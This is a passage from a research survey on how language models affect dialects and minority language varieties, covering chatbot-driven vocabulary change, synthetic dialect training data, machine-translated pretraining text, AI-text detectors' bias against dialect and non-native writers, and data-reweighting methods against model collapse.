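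The rise did not last for every word. By the final six months of the data, *delve* was 15% less common than its comparison in science podcasts and 35% less common in a sample of all podcasts, while *boast*, *meticulous* and *showcase* stayed above theirs. *Delve* could have declined because newer OpenAI models use it much less, or because by then it was widely known as a sign of AI writing.

Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment with 496 native English speakers. Each played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that consistently used one of two synonyms, such as *mug* rather than *cup*. In their own spoken descriptions, players used the chatbot's word 61% of the time and the other word 17% of the time. After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, they described new pictures without the chatbot and still used its word 58% of the time and the other word 23%. Only 15 people noticed the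 chatbot's choice of words.

So the influence does continue after people stop using the assistant, at least for a few minutes and for words that mean nearly the same thing. It is harder to tell whether the same holds for dialect words, because they can show where someone belongs, whereas few people feel any loyalty to *mug* over *cup*. The decline of *delve* suggests that speakers will drop a word when they dislike what others infer about them from it. This tendency could protect a dialect its speakers are proud of, but not one they have learned to be ashamed of.

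In the podcasts, the words that ChatGPT favoured became more common, but the words it avoided did not become correspondingly rarer. This is more reassuring, because losing a dialect would require people to stop using forms that models avoid. However, the researchers did not examine dialect words separately, and an analysis of common vocabulary could easily miss a change in rare forms.

*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) also found a moderate rise in AI-associated words in unscripted speech, smaller than the spikes in writing. It warns that models may be amplifying words that were already spreading, and that no one can observe what would have happened without the models. The comparisons by Yakura and colleagues answer part of this objection for the words they studied. Settling the question would take a long study that follows individual speakers and records how much model-written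 language each one encounters.

### From a common phrase to a rule

A habit that many people pick up can become something they expect of each other. *Technohybridism* (Liapis and Panagopoulos, 2026) describes a version of this process called *recursive semantic normalization*, in which people repeatedly adopt machine-generated wording, institutions keep it, and it helps settle how a community expresses and understands things. This does not require training a new model. It comes before model collapse because it determines what text later models can learn from.

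They separate four steps: a model generates a phrase, someone selects it, others take it up, and it persists. They also distinguish a regularity, which is what people often do, from a norm, which is what people hold each other to. In their account, a model's output has no authority of its own.

If an assistant replaces *do the needful* with *take the necessary action* in one employee's email, the change is minor on its own. But if the company copies the new phrase into its templates and managers start correcting the old one, the new phrase becomes a norm, and even employees who never use the assistant will learn it. *Delve* spread into speech by these steps but did not persist, whereas a standard phrase in a company template might persist for decades.

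The paper offers a framework but no new data, and is more about meanings than dialect. Its most useful point is that researchers should separate changes caused by machines from those that would have happened anyway. Schools and employers enforced a standard on speakers of minority varieties long before chatbots, so assistants are more likely to strengthen an existing norm than to create one. This makes the assistants' effect harder to measure.

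### Printing, television and predictive keyboards

The history of printing suggests that people can adopt a standard variety in writing without adopting it in speech. Low German was the written language of the Hanseatic League, a medieval trading network in northern Europe. During the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, northern German towns and printers largely replaced it with High German, the basis of today's standard. Printing contributed to this change, along with the league's decline and the Reformation. People kept speaking Low German for centuries after its written tradition had mostly ended, and some still do.

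Television changed speech less than many people expected, even though it exposed them to the standard accent for hours a day. *The Atlas of North American English* (2006), by the linguists William Labov, Sharon Ash and Charles Boberg, found that regional accents in North America were growing further apart after half a century of national broadcasting. But a 2013 study of Glasgow by Jane Stuart-Smith and colleagues linked strong engagement with the London soap opera *EastEnders* to London pronunciations such as *fink* for *think*. Contact with speakers from elsewhere and local social life also played a part.

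Linguists often argue that television has a weak effect because people adjust their speech to those they talk with, and a television does not reply. Chatbots do reply, and Yakura and colleagues note that players adopted the chatbot's words about as readily as people adopt a human partner's words in similar experiments. Television may therefore be a poor guide to how chatbots affect vocabulary. Most conversations with chatbots are still typed, so they have little influence on pronunciation.

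Spell-checkers and predictive keyboards are closer precedents for writing, since they act while a person types. Padmakumar and He cite an experiment in which predictive keyboards led people to write shorter image captions with fewer rare words. A spell-checker can remove a dialect spelling from every message without changing how anyone pronounces the word. For a variety such as Swiss German, which people write mainly in private messages, that would still be a serious loss to the written record.

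### Writing in one's own variety with an assistant

Assistants could also make it easier to write in a minority variety by completing sentences or checking spelling in that variety. *Generative AI and linguistic diversity in academic writing and publishing* (2026), a discussion among scholars of English, notes that the writing tool Grammarly already lists Indian English as an option beside the British and American standards. The listing may give Indian English more prestige, though the discussion does not establish how well the tool supports it.

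The same scholars found that models confuse Nigerian English with Nigerian Pidgin. When the scholars asked for a Nigerian English version of an academic paragraph, ChatGPT exaggerated the dialect's features so much that the result no longer read as academic prose, and Grammarly's assistant wrote Pidgin. A Nigerian scholar who wants to keep an educated Nigerian style would get little help from either.

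Models do better when the writer supplies some of the variety. Agarwal and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o switched to Indian suggestions once the preceding text gave it an Indian context. Navneet and colleagues identified the dialect markers in 200 texts and made the software copy them into its rewrites, which reduced the loss by 47%. This method requires a list of markers, so it protects only the forms on the list.

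There is also some evidence that models can write better dialect than they do by default. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* adjusted models' internal states to favour African American English (AAE), then compared how the original and adjusted versions continued 200 AAE openings. Three native speakers, who didn't know which version had written which text, judged the adjusted version a better match for the dialect in 73% of cases and the original in 10%. They found the adjusted version exaggerated in 5% of cases, compared with 35% for the original. The judges were members of the research team. They rated finished text, so the test doesn't show whether an AAE speaker would write more or better with such a tool.

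Thejaswi and colleagues propose an assistant that learns partly from its own user. In the earlier example, the dialect writers' use of their word settled at 52.5% when everyone shared a retrained model. If each person instead has a separate assistant that learns half from that person's writing, the equations give about 68%. If it learns only from that person's writing, the figure returns to 100%, because the assistant copies the writer. As a simple first step, Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the software ask for samples of the user's writing before it offers any suggestions.

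## Can synthetic text support a minority variety?

Synthetic text can teach a model to understand a minority variety and to tell it apart from its neighbours, but a model trained this way tends to use fewer of the variety's forms in its writing than speakers do. Developers make such text on purpose when people have written too little in a variety, a licence prevents existing text from being shared, or collecting more would cost too much. They apply rules that turn standard sentences into dialect, have a model write dialect conversations, or machine-translate good English text.

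### Rules that turn standard sentences into dialect

*VALUE* (2022) introduced 11 rules that turn standard American English into African American English (AAE), and native speakers checked the results. *Multi-VALUE* (2022) extended the method to other kinds of English, using rules from an atlas in which 87 linguists recorded 235 grammatical features across 75 varieties. The software works out the grammar of a sentence and changes it only where a rule fits. For example, to turn *he is running* into *he running*, it has to recognise *is* as a helping verb.

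The rules are useful for training because they preserve meaning. If people have labeled one sentence as following from another, the label is still correct after a rule rewrites the first sentence in dialect, so a developer can convert existing Standard English examples without relabeling them. *DADA* (2023) trained a small add-on to a model for each AAE rule, with 78,157 examples for dropped helping verbs and 331,784 for replaced words. *TADA* (2023) trained add-ons that work with many tasks and consistently made models more robust to dialect on a common set of English tests.

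Rule-generated training text contains only the forms that somebody wrote a rule for. If the same rules also produce the test sentences, a good score can't show which forms are missing.

### Five Korean dialects

Korean is a good language for measuring the shortfall because it has plenty of real dialect text for comparison. AI Hub, a Korean public data platform, offers transcribed conversations from five regions, but its licence forbids redistribution. Han (2026), in *Metric-Construction Coupling Inflates Measured Synthetic Dialect Recovery*, measured how much of the transcripts' benefit synthetic text could provide.

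Han's test set, KoDialectBench, has 1,000 items, 200 each from Gangwon, Gyeongsang, Jeolla, Chungcheong and Jeju. In the comprehension task, a model turns a dialect sentence into standard Korean. In the identification task, it chooses which of the five regions a sentence comes from. In the generation task, it rewrites a standard sentence in the dialect of a given region.

To make the training text, Han had a model write standard Korean sentences and then used rules to replace words and endings with dialect forms. The forms came from the real transcripts, apart from those reserved for the test. Han trained copies of one model, Qwen3.8-27B, on either real or synthetic examples and calculated a recovery rate:

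recovery = (score after synthetic training − starting score) / (score after real training − starting score)

The table shows the best synthetic result. The overlap scores run from 0 to 100 and compare short sequences of letters in the model's output with those in a reference sentence. For generation, the reference is what a speaker said.

| Task | Starting score | Synthetic training | Real training | Recovery |
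|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension, overlap | 50.7 | 69.5 | 80.1 | 63.7% |
| Identification, % correct | 24.7 | 74.6 | 79.4 | 91.2% |
| Generation, overlap | 45.2 | 59.0 | 64.2 | 72.4% |

The comparison favours the synthetic text, because the synthetic-text model trained on 26,600 examples and the real-text model on 8,600. With 8,600 synthetic examples, identification recovered only 71.3%, while comprehension recovered 64.2% and generation 67.9%, both close to the figures in the table. Tripling the synthetic text made the model better at telling the regions apart but not noticeably better at understanding them. Comprehension also looks worse on the stricter measure of exact matches with the standard reference sentence. The model trained on synthetic text matched it in 11.6% of cases, against 24.7% with real text and 2.2% at the start, a recovery of about 42%.

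Identification is the easiest task, possibly because one dialect word may be enough to identify the region. If the rules cover 60% of the dialect words that people use, the probability that they cover at least one of four such words in a message is 1 − 0.4⁴, or 97%. To write like a speaker, the model would also need the other 40%.

The synthetic text did little to avoid the licence's restrictions. AI Hub allows Han to publish models trained on the real transcripts, and Han has kept the synthetic sentences private because anyone could work out the protected word pairs from them.

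### When the scorer and the generator share a word list

Han also scored generation by counting dialect markers from a list. On "dialectness", which measures how many marked words a sentence contains, synthetic text recovered 92.3% of the gain from real text. On "region match", which measures whether the markers belong to the requested region, it recovered 119.3%, so synthetic text appeared to outperform real text.

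The word lists explain this. The rules could produce 10,020 forms for Gangwon, including all 8,802 markers on the scorer's list. They also covered every marker on the lists for the other four regions. If the rules and the scorer for the Saarbrücken dialect both included *Grumbier* but not *Troddwaa*, a model that used *Grumbier* at every opportunity would get full marks. A model trained on real speech would use both words but get no credit for *Troddwaa*, so it could score lower.

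To test this, Han withheld a fifth of the markers from the rules, generated new training text with the rest, and counted only the withheld markers. Both models in the table trained on 8,600 synthetic examples.

| Recovery | Rules with all markers | Rules without a fifth of them |
|---|---|---|
| Dialectness (withheld markers only) | 91.8% | 8.1% |
| Region match (withheld markers only) | 101.9% | 25.6% |
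| Comprehension | 64.2% | 67.6% |
| Identification | 71.3% | 73.3% |
| Generation, overlap with a speaker's sentence | 67.9% | 70.2% |

The model hardly ever wrote dialect forms that the rules had left out, yet it did no worse on the three measures that don't use the list. The small rises are within the variation between training runs. A second sample of synthetic text led to almost the same drop, to 8.4% and 28.1%. The two models in the table shared only two thirds of their source sentences, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled, but that difference could hardly explain a fall of 84 points.

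Han calls the problem *metric-construction coupling* and measures it as the share of the scorer's forms that the generator can produce. Han also scored the same saved model sentences with hundreds of different marker lists. The median recovery for dialectness rose from −55% when the lists had no forms in common with the rules to 85% when the rules could produce every form on the list. The figures at the low end are very unstable, but they do not overlap with those at the high end.

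In each region, the rules that generated the synthetic text could not produce between a third and a half of the distinct dialect forms in the test sentences. Han also counted how many letters each model changed when it turned a standard sentence into dialect. The model trained on real text changed 56% as many letters as speakers did, and the model trained on synthetic text changed 45% as many. The amount of change varied between regions 76% as much as it did for speakers after training on real text, but only 31% as much after training on synthetic text.

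In a small trial with six new sentences, the synthetic model was more likely to give a different version for each region, which is some evidence on the other side. No Korean speakers judged any of the output. The overlap score also penalises correct dialect sentences that differ from the transcript, so 72.4% may not fairly measure how well the model writes.

### Dialogues written by a model

The English atlas covers grammar but not vocabulary or spelling, and some of its entries are too general to follow. For instance, it lists a plural form of *you* but not whether a given variety prefers *y'all* or *youse*. *DialectLLM* (Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier method, which gave the atlas's rules to a language model, had an Irish user ask "Thou have any tips", which Irish reviewers called archaic. The paper's own version uses *ye*, and *hot press* for a linen closet.

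Oh and colleagues asked linguists and other native speakers to rate how common each feature is in their variety. A model then wrote conversations in standard American English and rewrote them in eight other national varieties, from Nigerian to Scottish English. It had to apply the grammar rules one at a time, because models tend to revert to standard grammar even when instructed not to. It also made mistakes that people had to catch, such as using the British *aubergine* instead of *eggplant* in Australian English. Native speakers preferred these conversations to those from an earlier method in about 99% of comparisons.

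Training on these conversations made Qwen3-8B better at identifying which country a real text came from. Its accuracy on an established collection of world English rose from 38.9% to 58.3%, with nine options to choose from. Accuracy on ordinary writing would probably be lower, because the researchers had removed texts without dialect features. They tested generation only by having models choose between ready-made replies, which is closer to recognition than to writing.

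The conversations contain only part of each variety by design. The reviewers judged that an assistant's replies should avoid up to 90% of the atlas's grammatical features, depending on the variety, even where users would write them. Native speakers who saw both kinds of reply preferred the one with fewer of these features in 81% of cases and the one with more in 4%. Avoiding them may well be right for a shopping assistant, but if such replies became training text, the next model would learn the spelling and vocabulary of Irish English and very little of its grammar.

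### Translating good English text

Machine translation can produce far more text than either of these methods. In *Multilingual Language Model Pretraining using Machine-translated Data* (2025), Wang, Lu and colleagues translated 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu into nine languages, sentence by sentence. The resulting collection, TransWebEdu, has 1.7 trillion tokens including the English. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained only on this collection averaged 43.8% on Swahili multiple-choice tests and 38.5% on Welsh ones. Both scores are low, but they were the highest of all the models compared, including some larger ones. The next-best scores were 40.3% and 37.3%.

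*MultiSynt/MT* (Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues, 2026) presents 4.8 trillion translated tokens in 36 languages. The researchers tested the text in Danish, Dutch, Italian, Portuguese and Swedish. Models trained on the translations needed 28 billion tokens to reach the average score that models trained on native web text reached after 100 billion. With 100 billion tokens each, the models trained on translations scored about 15% higher.

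Part of that gain comes from document selection rather than translation, because the English source had passed a strict quality filter and the native documents were less carefully chosen. Many tests for smaller languages are also translated from English, and Idahl and colleagues found that test questions tended to resemble the translated documents more than the native ones. The standard tests also failed to distinguish good translation systems from worse ones, although a model that judged fluency could.

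Translated text does less well when a test depends on local language or culture. The table combines results from Wang and colleagues with those from *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation* (Velasco and Roque, 2025), a study of smaller models. The figures are percentages of correct answers, adjusted in the last two rows for unequal numbers of examples in each category. The last column shows results for a model trained on native text in the language.

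| Test | Translated text only | Translated, then some native text | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| French vocabulary | 63.0 | 76.5 | 78.2 |
| French grammar | 67.2 | 73.1 | 79.8 |
| Everyday reasoning, standard Indonesian | 49.6 | 59.8 | 66.4 |
| Everyday reasoning, colloquial Jakarta Indonesian | 48.1 | 55.5 | 58.9 |
| Indonesian, positive or negative opinion | 62.6 | 63.7 | 63.7 |
| Indonesian, spotting abusive comments | 45.2 | 48.3 | 54.7 |

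Indonesians wrote the reasoning questions themselves, and each has two possible answers. The model trained only on translations did no better than guessing. Wang and colleagues then continued its training with real web text that made up less than 3% of the total. It gained 10 points in standard Indonesian, 7 in the colloquial variety and 13 in French vocabulary. Some of the gain probably came from new topics and registers, because the translated collection was almost entirely educational writing.

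Velasco and Roque's models judged opinions as well after training on translated text as on native text, but translated text left them worse at recognising abuse. Insults depend heavily on local words and on what people find offensive. Another billion tokens of Indonesian closed only about a third of the gap.

On other measures, a model trained first on translated text and then on native text often beat one trained only on native text. In Tamil, models trained on translated text and then on 2.5 billion native tokens predicted native text better than models trained on 5 billion native tokens alone. The translation system scored only 4.6 out of 100 on a common test of English-to-Tamil translation, so even poor translations can give a model a useful start.

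Velasco and Roque also tried simplifying the English before translating it, hoping to reduce errors. This cut the number of different words in the English text from 12.7 million to 9.6 million, and the resulting models were worse at predicting native text at every size. They recommend translating the original because a more varied source text transfers better.

Translation into English probably also loses vocabulary, as in the earlier French and Spanish translation experiments. *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (Kunz, 2026) compared 100-megabyte samples of native English web text and of English translations from 24 languages. The native sample contained about 836,000 different words, and the translated samples contained between 351,000 and 611,000. Some of the difference must come from the source texts, since web collections in small languages cover fewer topics.

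Kunz trained small models on a gigabyte of each kind of text and found a similar pattern. Of the models trained on translations, the best used text translated from Swedish. It scored 74.4% on a test of English grammar, compared with 75.4% for the model trained on native text. But it predicted native web text less well, with a perplexity of 21.0 compared with 15.3, so it learned the grammar almost as well but much less of the range of the language. Kunz expects translations into smaller languages to be worse, because models are best at English.

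Norwegian has two written standards, Bokmål and the less common Nynorsk. Idahl and colleagues found that in both, models trained on native text did better on idioms and local knowledge. Their translated collection holds 79 times as much Nynorsk as the largest comparable native one, and 182 times as much Maltese. If a developer merged the two Maltese collections without reweighting them, native text would make up about half a percent of the result. In the earlier calculation of recursive loss, a variant that people use 10% of the time fell to about 0.1% when the human share was 1%. Translation systems may narrow a language at a different rate, but native forms would still have very little weight in such a mixture.

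### Synthetic speech

Many African languages lack transcribed recordings, which cost more than $100 an hour to collect. In *Synthetic Voice Data for Automatic Speech Recognition in African Languages*, DeRenzi, Dixon and colleagues (2025) had language models write sentences and a synthetic voice read them, for less than 1% of that cost. In Hausa, 250 real and 250 synthetic hours worked about as well as 500 real hours, and 250 real hours alone worked nearly as well. On the largest test set, the speech recognition software got 23.0% of words wrong with 250 real hours alone, 22.9% or 23.0% with synthetic speech added, and 22.5% with 500 real hours. For Chichewa, which had only 34 real hours, synthetic speech cut errors by about 6%. For Dholuo, the result depended on the test.

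Of 700,000 Chichewa sentences that one model generated, only 37% were distinct. A reviewer found that GPT-4o's sentences in Kanuri, a language of West and Central Africa, were actually good Hausa. Three of ten native Kanuri speakers had still rated them above every other model's, so a developer who asked only those three would have filled a Kanuri collection with Hausa.

In *Dialect-Robust Speech Language Models with Synthetic Pseudo-Dialect Augmentation*, Mitsumori, Mizumoto and Fujita (2026) had a model rewrite standard sentences as dialect and a standard-accented voice read them aloud. Training on this speech gave slightly better translations of real Japanese and Swiss German dialect speech into English than training on the same amount of synthetic standard speech, but made no difference for Chinese. The trained model still left a Kanazawa verb for "pick up" out of its translation. As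 in the Korean experiment, training on made-up dialect did not teach the model words that were missing from the training text.

### Which side of a translation should be synthetic?

To train models to translate into and out of a minority variety, developers can pair human text in that variety with model-generated translations. Vamvas, Pérez Prat and colleagues (2026) tested this on Romansh in *Translation Asymmetry in LLMs as a Data Augmentation Factor*. Five of the six written varieties of Romansh are regional. The sixth, Rumantsch Grischun, is a standard constructed for official use and accounts for most of the Romansh on the web.

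Like Apertus, other models understand all six Romansh varieties but mix them up when writing. When the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to translate German into Sutsilvan, the smallest variety, the output matched a reference translation in Rumantsch Grischun much better than one in Sutsilvan. The scores were 27.2 and 10.0 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

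They then trained versions of the same translation system, all on a modest set of human translations and dictionary entries. One version also received German texts that Gemini had translated into Romansh, and another also received Romansh texts that Gemini had translated into German. The table shows how well each version translated from German into Romansh.

| Extra training text | Into Rumantsch Grischun | Into Sutsilvan | Average over seven tests |
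|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.9 | 29.2 | 29.2 |
| Human German, synthetic Romansh | 41.4 | 12.1 | 26.6 |
| Human Romansh, synthetic German | 48.1 | 40.6 | 42.5 |

Adding synthetic Romansh to the training data improved the system's translations into the standard variety, which Gemini already wrote best, but made its translations into Sutsilvan far worse than with no added text. Adding human-written Romansh paired with synthetic German improved both. Seventeen raters then judged translations in the six varieties, and Vamvas and colleagues conclude that their system is the first to write each variety fluently.

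Mistakes in the synthetic German do little damage here because the system learns to write Sutsilvan from sentences that people wrote. The method needs such sentences, however. Vamvas and colleagues had 140 million tokens of Romansh, mostly from websites, newspapers and schoolbooks, but a dialect that people write mainly in private messages has no such supply.

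## Which ways of assembling training data keep rare varieties?

Only new text from speakers can add forms that a collection lacks. The other methods make better use of existing human text by finding it, repeating it or changing how a model trains on it. Researchers have tested most of these methods on standard English or on whole languages, so the case for using them on dialects is based largely on calculation.

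### Archives, labels and watermarks

ChatGPT cannot have written text saved before November 2022, but older software may have translated it. Such text is easy to collect because Common Crawl and Wikipedia both keep dated copies. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (Ozaman, 2026) describes a Kazakh archive of this kind, with 3,811 passages from encyclopaedia articles, news, general web pages and student essays. After cleaning the collection, Ozaman, a native speaker, read 52 passages and judged only 33 valid. Twelve were broken or cut short, two were boilerplate or partly Russian, and five read like machine translation. One person's judgement of 52 passages is a rough measure, but it fits what Thompson and colleagues found in web text from before 2020.

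An archive also stops growing, so it contains no words coined since 2022 and very little of any variety that people have only recently begun to write online. It works better as a permanent part of the training text than as all of it.

Developers can label text they generate themselves. Zaghouani (2026), in *The Generator-Eraser Paradox*, recommends storing it apart from human text and recording which model wrote it, when, and from what prompt. This takes little effort, but the label is usually lost once somebody copies the text to a web page.

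A *watermark* puts the label into the wording. In a common design, a secret key splits the vocabulary in two before the model chooses each word, and the software makes the words in one half slightly more likely. People who don't know the key pick these favoured words about half the time. If 140 words of a 200-word text are favoured, the odds of this happening by chance are below one in ten million. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) points out that this calculation holds for any kind of text, so it should not penalise unusual writers. But a watermark identifies only text from models whose makers use one, and *FORTIFAI* (Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that few do.

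### Do detectors mistake dialect for machine writing?

When text has no date or label, developers have to rely on software that guesses from the writing whether a machine produced it. Many of these detectors treat predictable text as a sign of machine writing, so they can wrongly flag people with a small vocabulary. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023) tested seven detectors on 91 English essays by Chinese students and 88 by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors flagged 61.3% of the Chinese students' essays and 5.1% of the Americans', according to Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026) in *Different Time, Different Language*. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) reports that sixteen detectors tested in 2026 also flagged learners' essays more often.

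*The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) reports Turnitin's reply that its detector showed a significant gap only on texts shorter than its 300-word minimum. This offers little reassurance about dialects, which people mostly write in short messages and comments.

In Czech, by contrast, Al Ali and colleagues found that essays by non-native speakers were harder for a model to predict than essays by Czech schoolchildren. A small vocabulary makes writing more predictable and grammatical mistakes make it less so, and Czech offers more chances for mistakes because its words have many endings. A simple detector flagged 8.7% of the non-native essays and 6.2% of the children's as machine-written, a difference that was not statistically significant. The same detector flagged 80% of thesis abstracts from 2020 and 2021. It was trained on news, magazines, non-fiction and fiction,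 so it apparently mistook an unfamiliar register for machine-written text.

Yang found that models also have more difficulty predicting African American English (AAE) than standard English. A detector that flags text only for being predictable should therefore rarely mistake AAE for machine text. Detectors that learn from examples use other cues, and their errors are harder to foresee.

*BAID* (Basu, Zhang and Raheja, 2025) tested four detectors on human texts in AAE, Singaporean English and standard American English, and on model-written imitations of each. All four had lower recall on the two minority varieties, though the gap was a single point for one detector. Another detector, E5, had a recall of 97% in standard English, 71% in AAE and 35% in Singaporean English. The paper is unclear about whether recall means the share of human texts or of machine texts that a detector labels correctly.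 If it means human texts, E5 wrongly flagged 65% of the Singaporean texts as machine-written, compared with 3% of the standard ones.

The paper's other figures make the comparison less useful. The collection pairs each human text with a machine one, so guessing would be right about half the time. Of the twelve combinations of detector and variety, only the detector Desklib on standard English did better than that, so these detectors are a poor way to sort short informal texts in any variety.

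The choice of detector can matter more than any general bias. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran thirteen detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native English speakers wrote between 2018 and 2022. The share of manuscripts flagged ranged from 0% to 100% across detectors. After professional editors polished the English, one detector's rate fell from 16.7% to 7.6% and another's rose from 25.2% to 31.6%.

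Ozaman found similar disagreement in Kazakh, where one public detector flagged 81.4% of the human passages and another flagged no passages, human or machine-written. A detector that Ozaman trained on Kazakh flagged 7.6% of human passages at full length and 24.4% when they were cut to their first 50 words. The rate rose partly because the machine-written training examples were shorter than the human ones, so the detector had learned to associate short texts with machine writing. Machine text converted from Cyrillic to Latin letters got past every detector until Ozaman added a step to convert it back. Many varieties, including Arabic dialects in text messages, are written in more than one script.

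Ozaman's final system corrected for length and script. It wrongly flagged 0.9% of human passages and caught 85.2% of text from models whose output it had trained on, but only 61.3% of text from two models built for Kazakh. Ozaman chose the settings while looking at the test results, so the system would probably do somewhat worse in use.

Even an imperfect detector could help a small language considerably. In the earlier example, a language has 10,000 human pages and 90,000 model-written ones, and a variant that people use 10% of the time ends up at 1.5%. If a detector removes 0.9% of the human pages and 85.2% of the model-written ones, the human share rises from 10% to 43% and the variant settles at about 6.1%. If it catches only 61.3% of the model-written pages, the human share is 22% and the variant settles at about 3.4%. This assumes that the detector's mistakes are unrelated to the variant.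 If it classifies pages as model-written because they contain the variant, filtering removes the pages that the developer wants to keep. Training a detector like Ozaman's also takes thousands of reliable human passages, which many dialects lack.

Developers can weight pages by a detector's score instead of deleting them. Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, sampled training texts at random, favouring those the detector rated more likely to be human, and used no text more than ten times. They trained two small models over nine generations on mixtures of Wikipedia articles and model output. Perplexity was between 1.5% and 26% lower than when the models trained on everything. When half the mixture was human, the method gave better results than training on the human text alone.

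The experiment used only English Wikipedia text, so it did not test dialects directly. The formula gives each text a weight of (1 − *q*)^*b*, where *q* is the detector's estimate of the probability that a machine wrote it and *b* is at least 1. With *b* = 2, the software draws a page rated 60% likely to be machine-made a quarter as often as one rated 20%. If the detector had a modest bias against a dialect, text in that dialect would therefore lose most of its weight.

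### Showing the model small varieties more often

Albalak, Elazar and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models*, treat filtering and reweighting as the same operation, which assigns each text a number of copies. A filter allows only zero or one, and reweighting allows more. The usual rule samples each language in proportion to its size raised to a power *t*:

share of a variety = (its size)^*t* / (sum of all the sizes, each raised to *t*)

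At *t* = 1 the shares stay as they are, and at *t* = 0 every variety gets the same share. A common choice is about 0.3, which *Latent Core Tokenizer* (2026) used for 104 languages. The table shows the effect on three varieties when a model trains on 10 million documents. The last column uses a different rule, which divides the total equally but never repeats a document more than ten times.

| Documents available | Share at *t* = 1 | Share at *t* = 0.3 | Times the model sees each document at *t* = 0.3 | Share with at most ten repeats |
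|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000,000 | 99.0% | 76.1% | 0.76 | 89.9% |
| 100,000 | 1.0% | 19.1% | 19 | 10.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 4.8% | 480 | 0.1% |

The smallest variety's share grows almost 500-fold, but only because the model trains on the same thousand documents about 480 times each. Models are more likely to memorise passages that they see more often. *Shared Path* (2025) describes the trend as nearly log-linear, which means that each doubling of the copies adds a similar amount of risk, and 480 copies is almost nine doublings. A model that has memorised its dialect text may reproduce someone's forum post, including personal details. It may also write like the few people who supplied the documents. Repetition also adds no words that the thousand documents lack.

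A limit of ten repeats is much safer, but it raises the smallest variety to only ten times its natural share, or one document in a thousand.

Reweighting can also lower performance in the large languages, which is the main reason developers hesitate to use it. In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) trained models with 3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, always 40% English. When the other 25 languages kept their natural proportions, the models averaged 50.1% on English tests. When those languages were weighted by their size raised to a power of about 0.3, the average fell to 43.2%, even though the amount of English was the same. Foroutan and colleagues think English had been benefiting from related languages such as German and French, which lost text to smaller languages under the reweighting.

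They also warn that oversampling very small languages brings in noisy text. In the earlier example of a language detector, only 8% of a small language's collection was in that language, and reweighting would repeat the other 92% as often as the genuine text. They advise spending money on cleaning and enlarging small collections rather than on balancing them.

*Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025), which describes a 1.5-billion-parameter model, reports the same trade-off. When the developers lowered the power from about 0.7 to 0.3, perplexity fell from 3.55 to 3.22 for low-resource languages but rose from 7.47 to 8.42 for one large language. They cared more about the large languages, so they decided against reweighting.

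Reweighting languages has worked better in speech recognition. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025), a system for more than 1,600 languages, had by far its highest error rates in low-resource languages when its developers did not reweight the training data. It did best when every language got the same share. Reweighting may suit speech collections because people usually record them in a known language, so fewer mislabelled items get repeated.

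All of these developers weighted whole languages. To weight African American English (AAE) separately within English, they would first have to identify text written in it, but native speakers saw features of AAE in fewer than half of the web pages that a classifier had labelled as AAE.

### Changing how the model learns

Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues keep the training text as it is and change the *loss*, which measures how wrong each of the model's guesses is. Models tend to be more confident about their own output than about human text they have not seen. The researchers' *truncated cross-entropy* therefore ignores every token to which the model already gives more than a set probability, typically 90%, so the model learns only from tokens it is less sure of.

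Researchers tested the new loss on English text with two models of about a billion parameters each, over six rounds. In each round, the latest model rewrote all the earlier text and the researchers added one new block of human text, so the human share fell to about a sixth. On a collection of Wikipedia articles, the new loss raised the average score on three tests from 59.4% to 61.1% for one model and from 60.6% to 61.5% for the other. The tests covered grammar, everyday reasoning and facts from the training text.

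The main result is how long a model kept its recall of facts from the first block above 75%. The improvement is 2.3 times in the paper's abstract but 1.7 times in its conclusion. The overall token frequencies of the generated text also stayed closer to those of the original, but the researchers did not examine rare words separately or use any dialect text.

The method should help rare forms in principle, and a simplified calculation suggests by how much. Suppose writers use a dialect word 5% of the time and the standard word 95%. Once the model gives the standard word a probability above 90%, training skips it, while each use of the dialect word lowers that probability again. The dialect word would settle near 10%, twice its real rate. This counteracts the effect of a low sampling temperature, but it would also make typing errors more common. The researchers saw a related problem in a simulation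 with a bell curve, where a threshold of 0.85 delayed the loss of variety but a threshold of 0.80 could make the spread grow without limit.

In *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters*, Han, Liang and colleagues (2025) train a small network to choose which generated examples the next model should learn from. The network learns to prefer examples that pull the model's estimates back towards a trusted reference. The researchers tested it only in simulations using artificial bell curves with two to 25 variables, not on text. The estimated average stayed close to the true one even when the amount of data grew slowly.

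This method seems badly suited to dialects. The researchers trained the network by labelling the 70% of points nearest the true average as good and the rest as bad. Such a filter preserves the average by discarding the points furthest from it, and it resembles the selection rule that reduces variety in Qiao and colleagues' proof. The method also needs a good reference, and a developer who had a reliable description of how people write a dialect would already have solved much of the problem.

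### Collecting new text and speech

The evidence is strongest for using real dialect text, since models learned more from it than from synthetic dialect in both the Korean and the Romansh experiments.

Existing collections differ greatly in size and content, as Zaghouani's comparison of nine Arabic dialect resources shows. Gumar, the largest such collection for Gulf Arabic, holds about 110 million words of novels posted on internet forums. For MADAR, speakers from 25 cities translated the same 2,000 travel sentences into their own dialects, and speakers from five of those cities translated 10,000 more. MADAR is very good for comparing dialects, but a model could not learn from it how people in Tunis argue or gossip. Tweets are easier to collect, but Zaghouani warns that they overrepresent cities, young people and certain countries.

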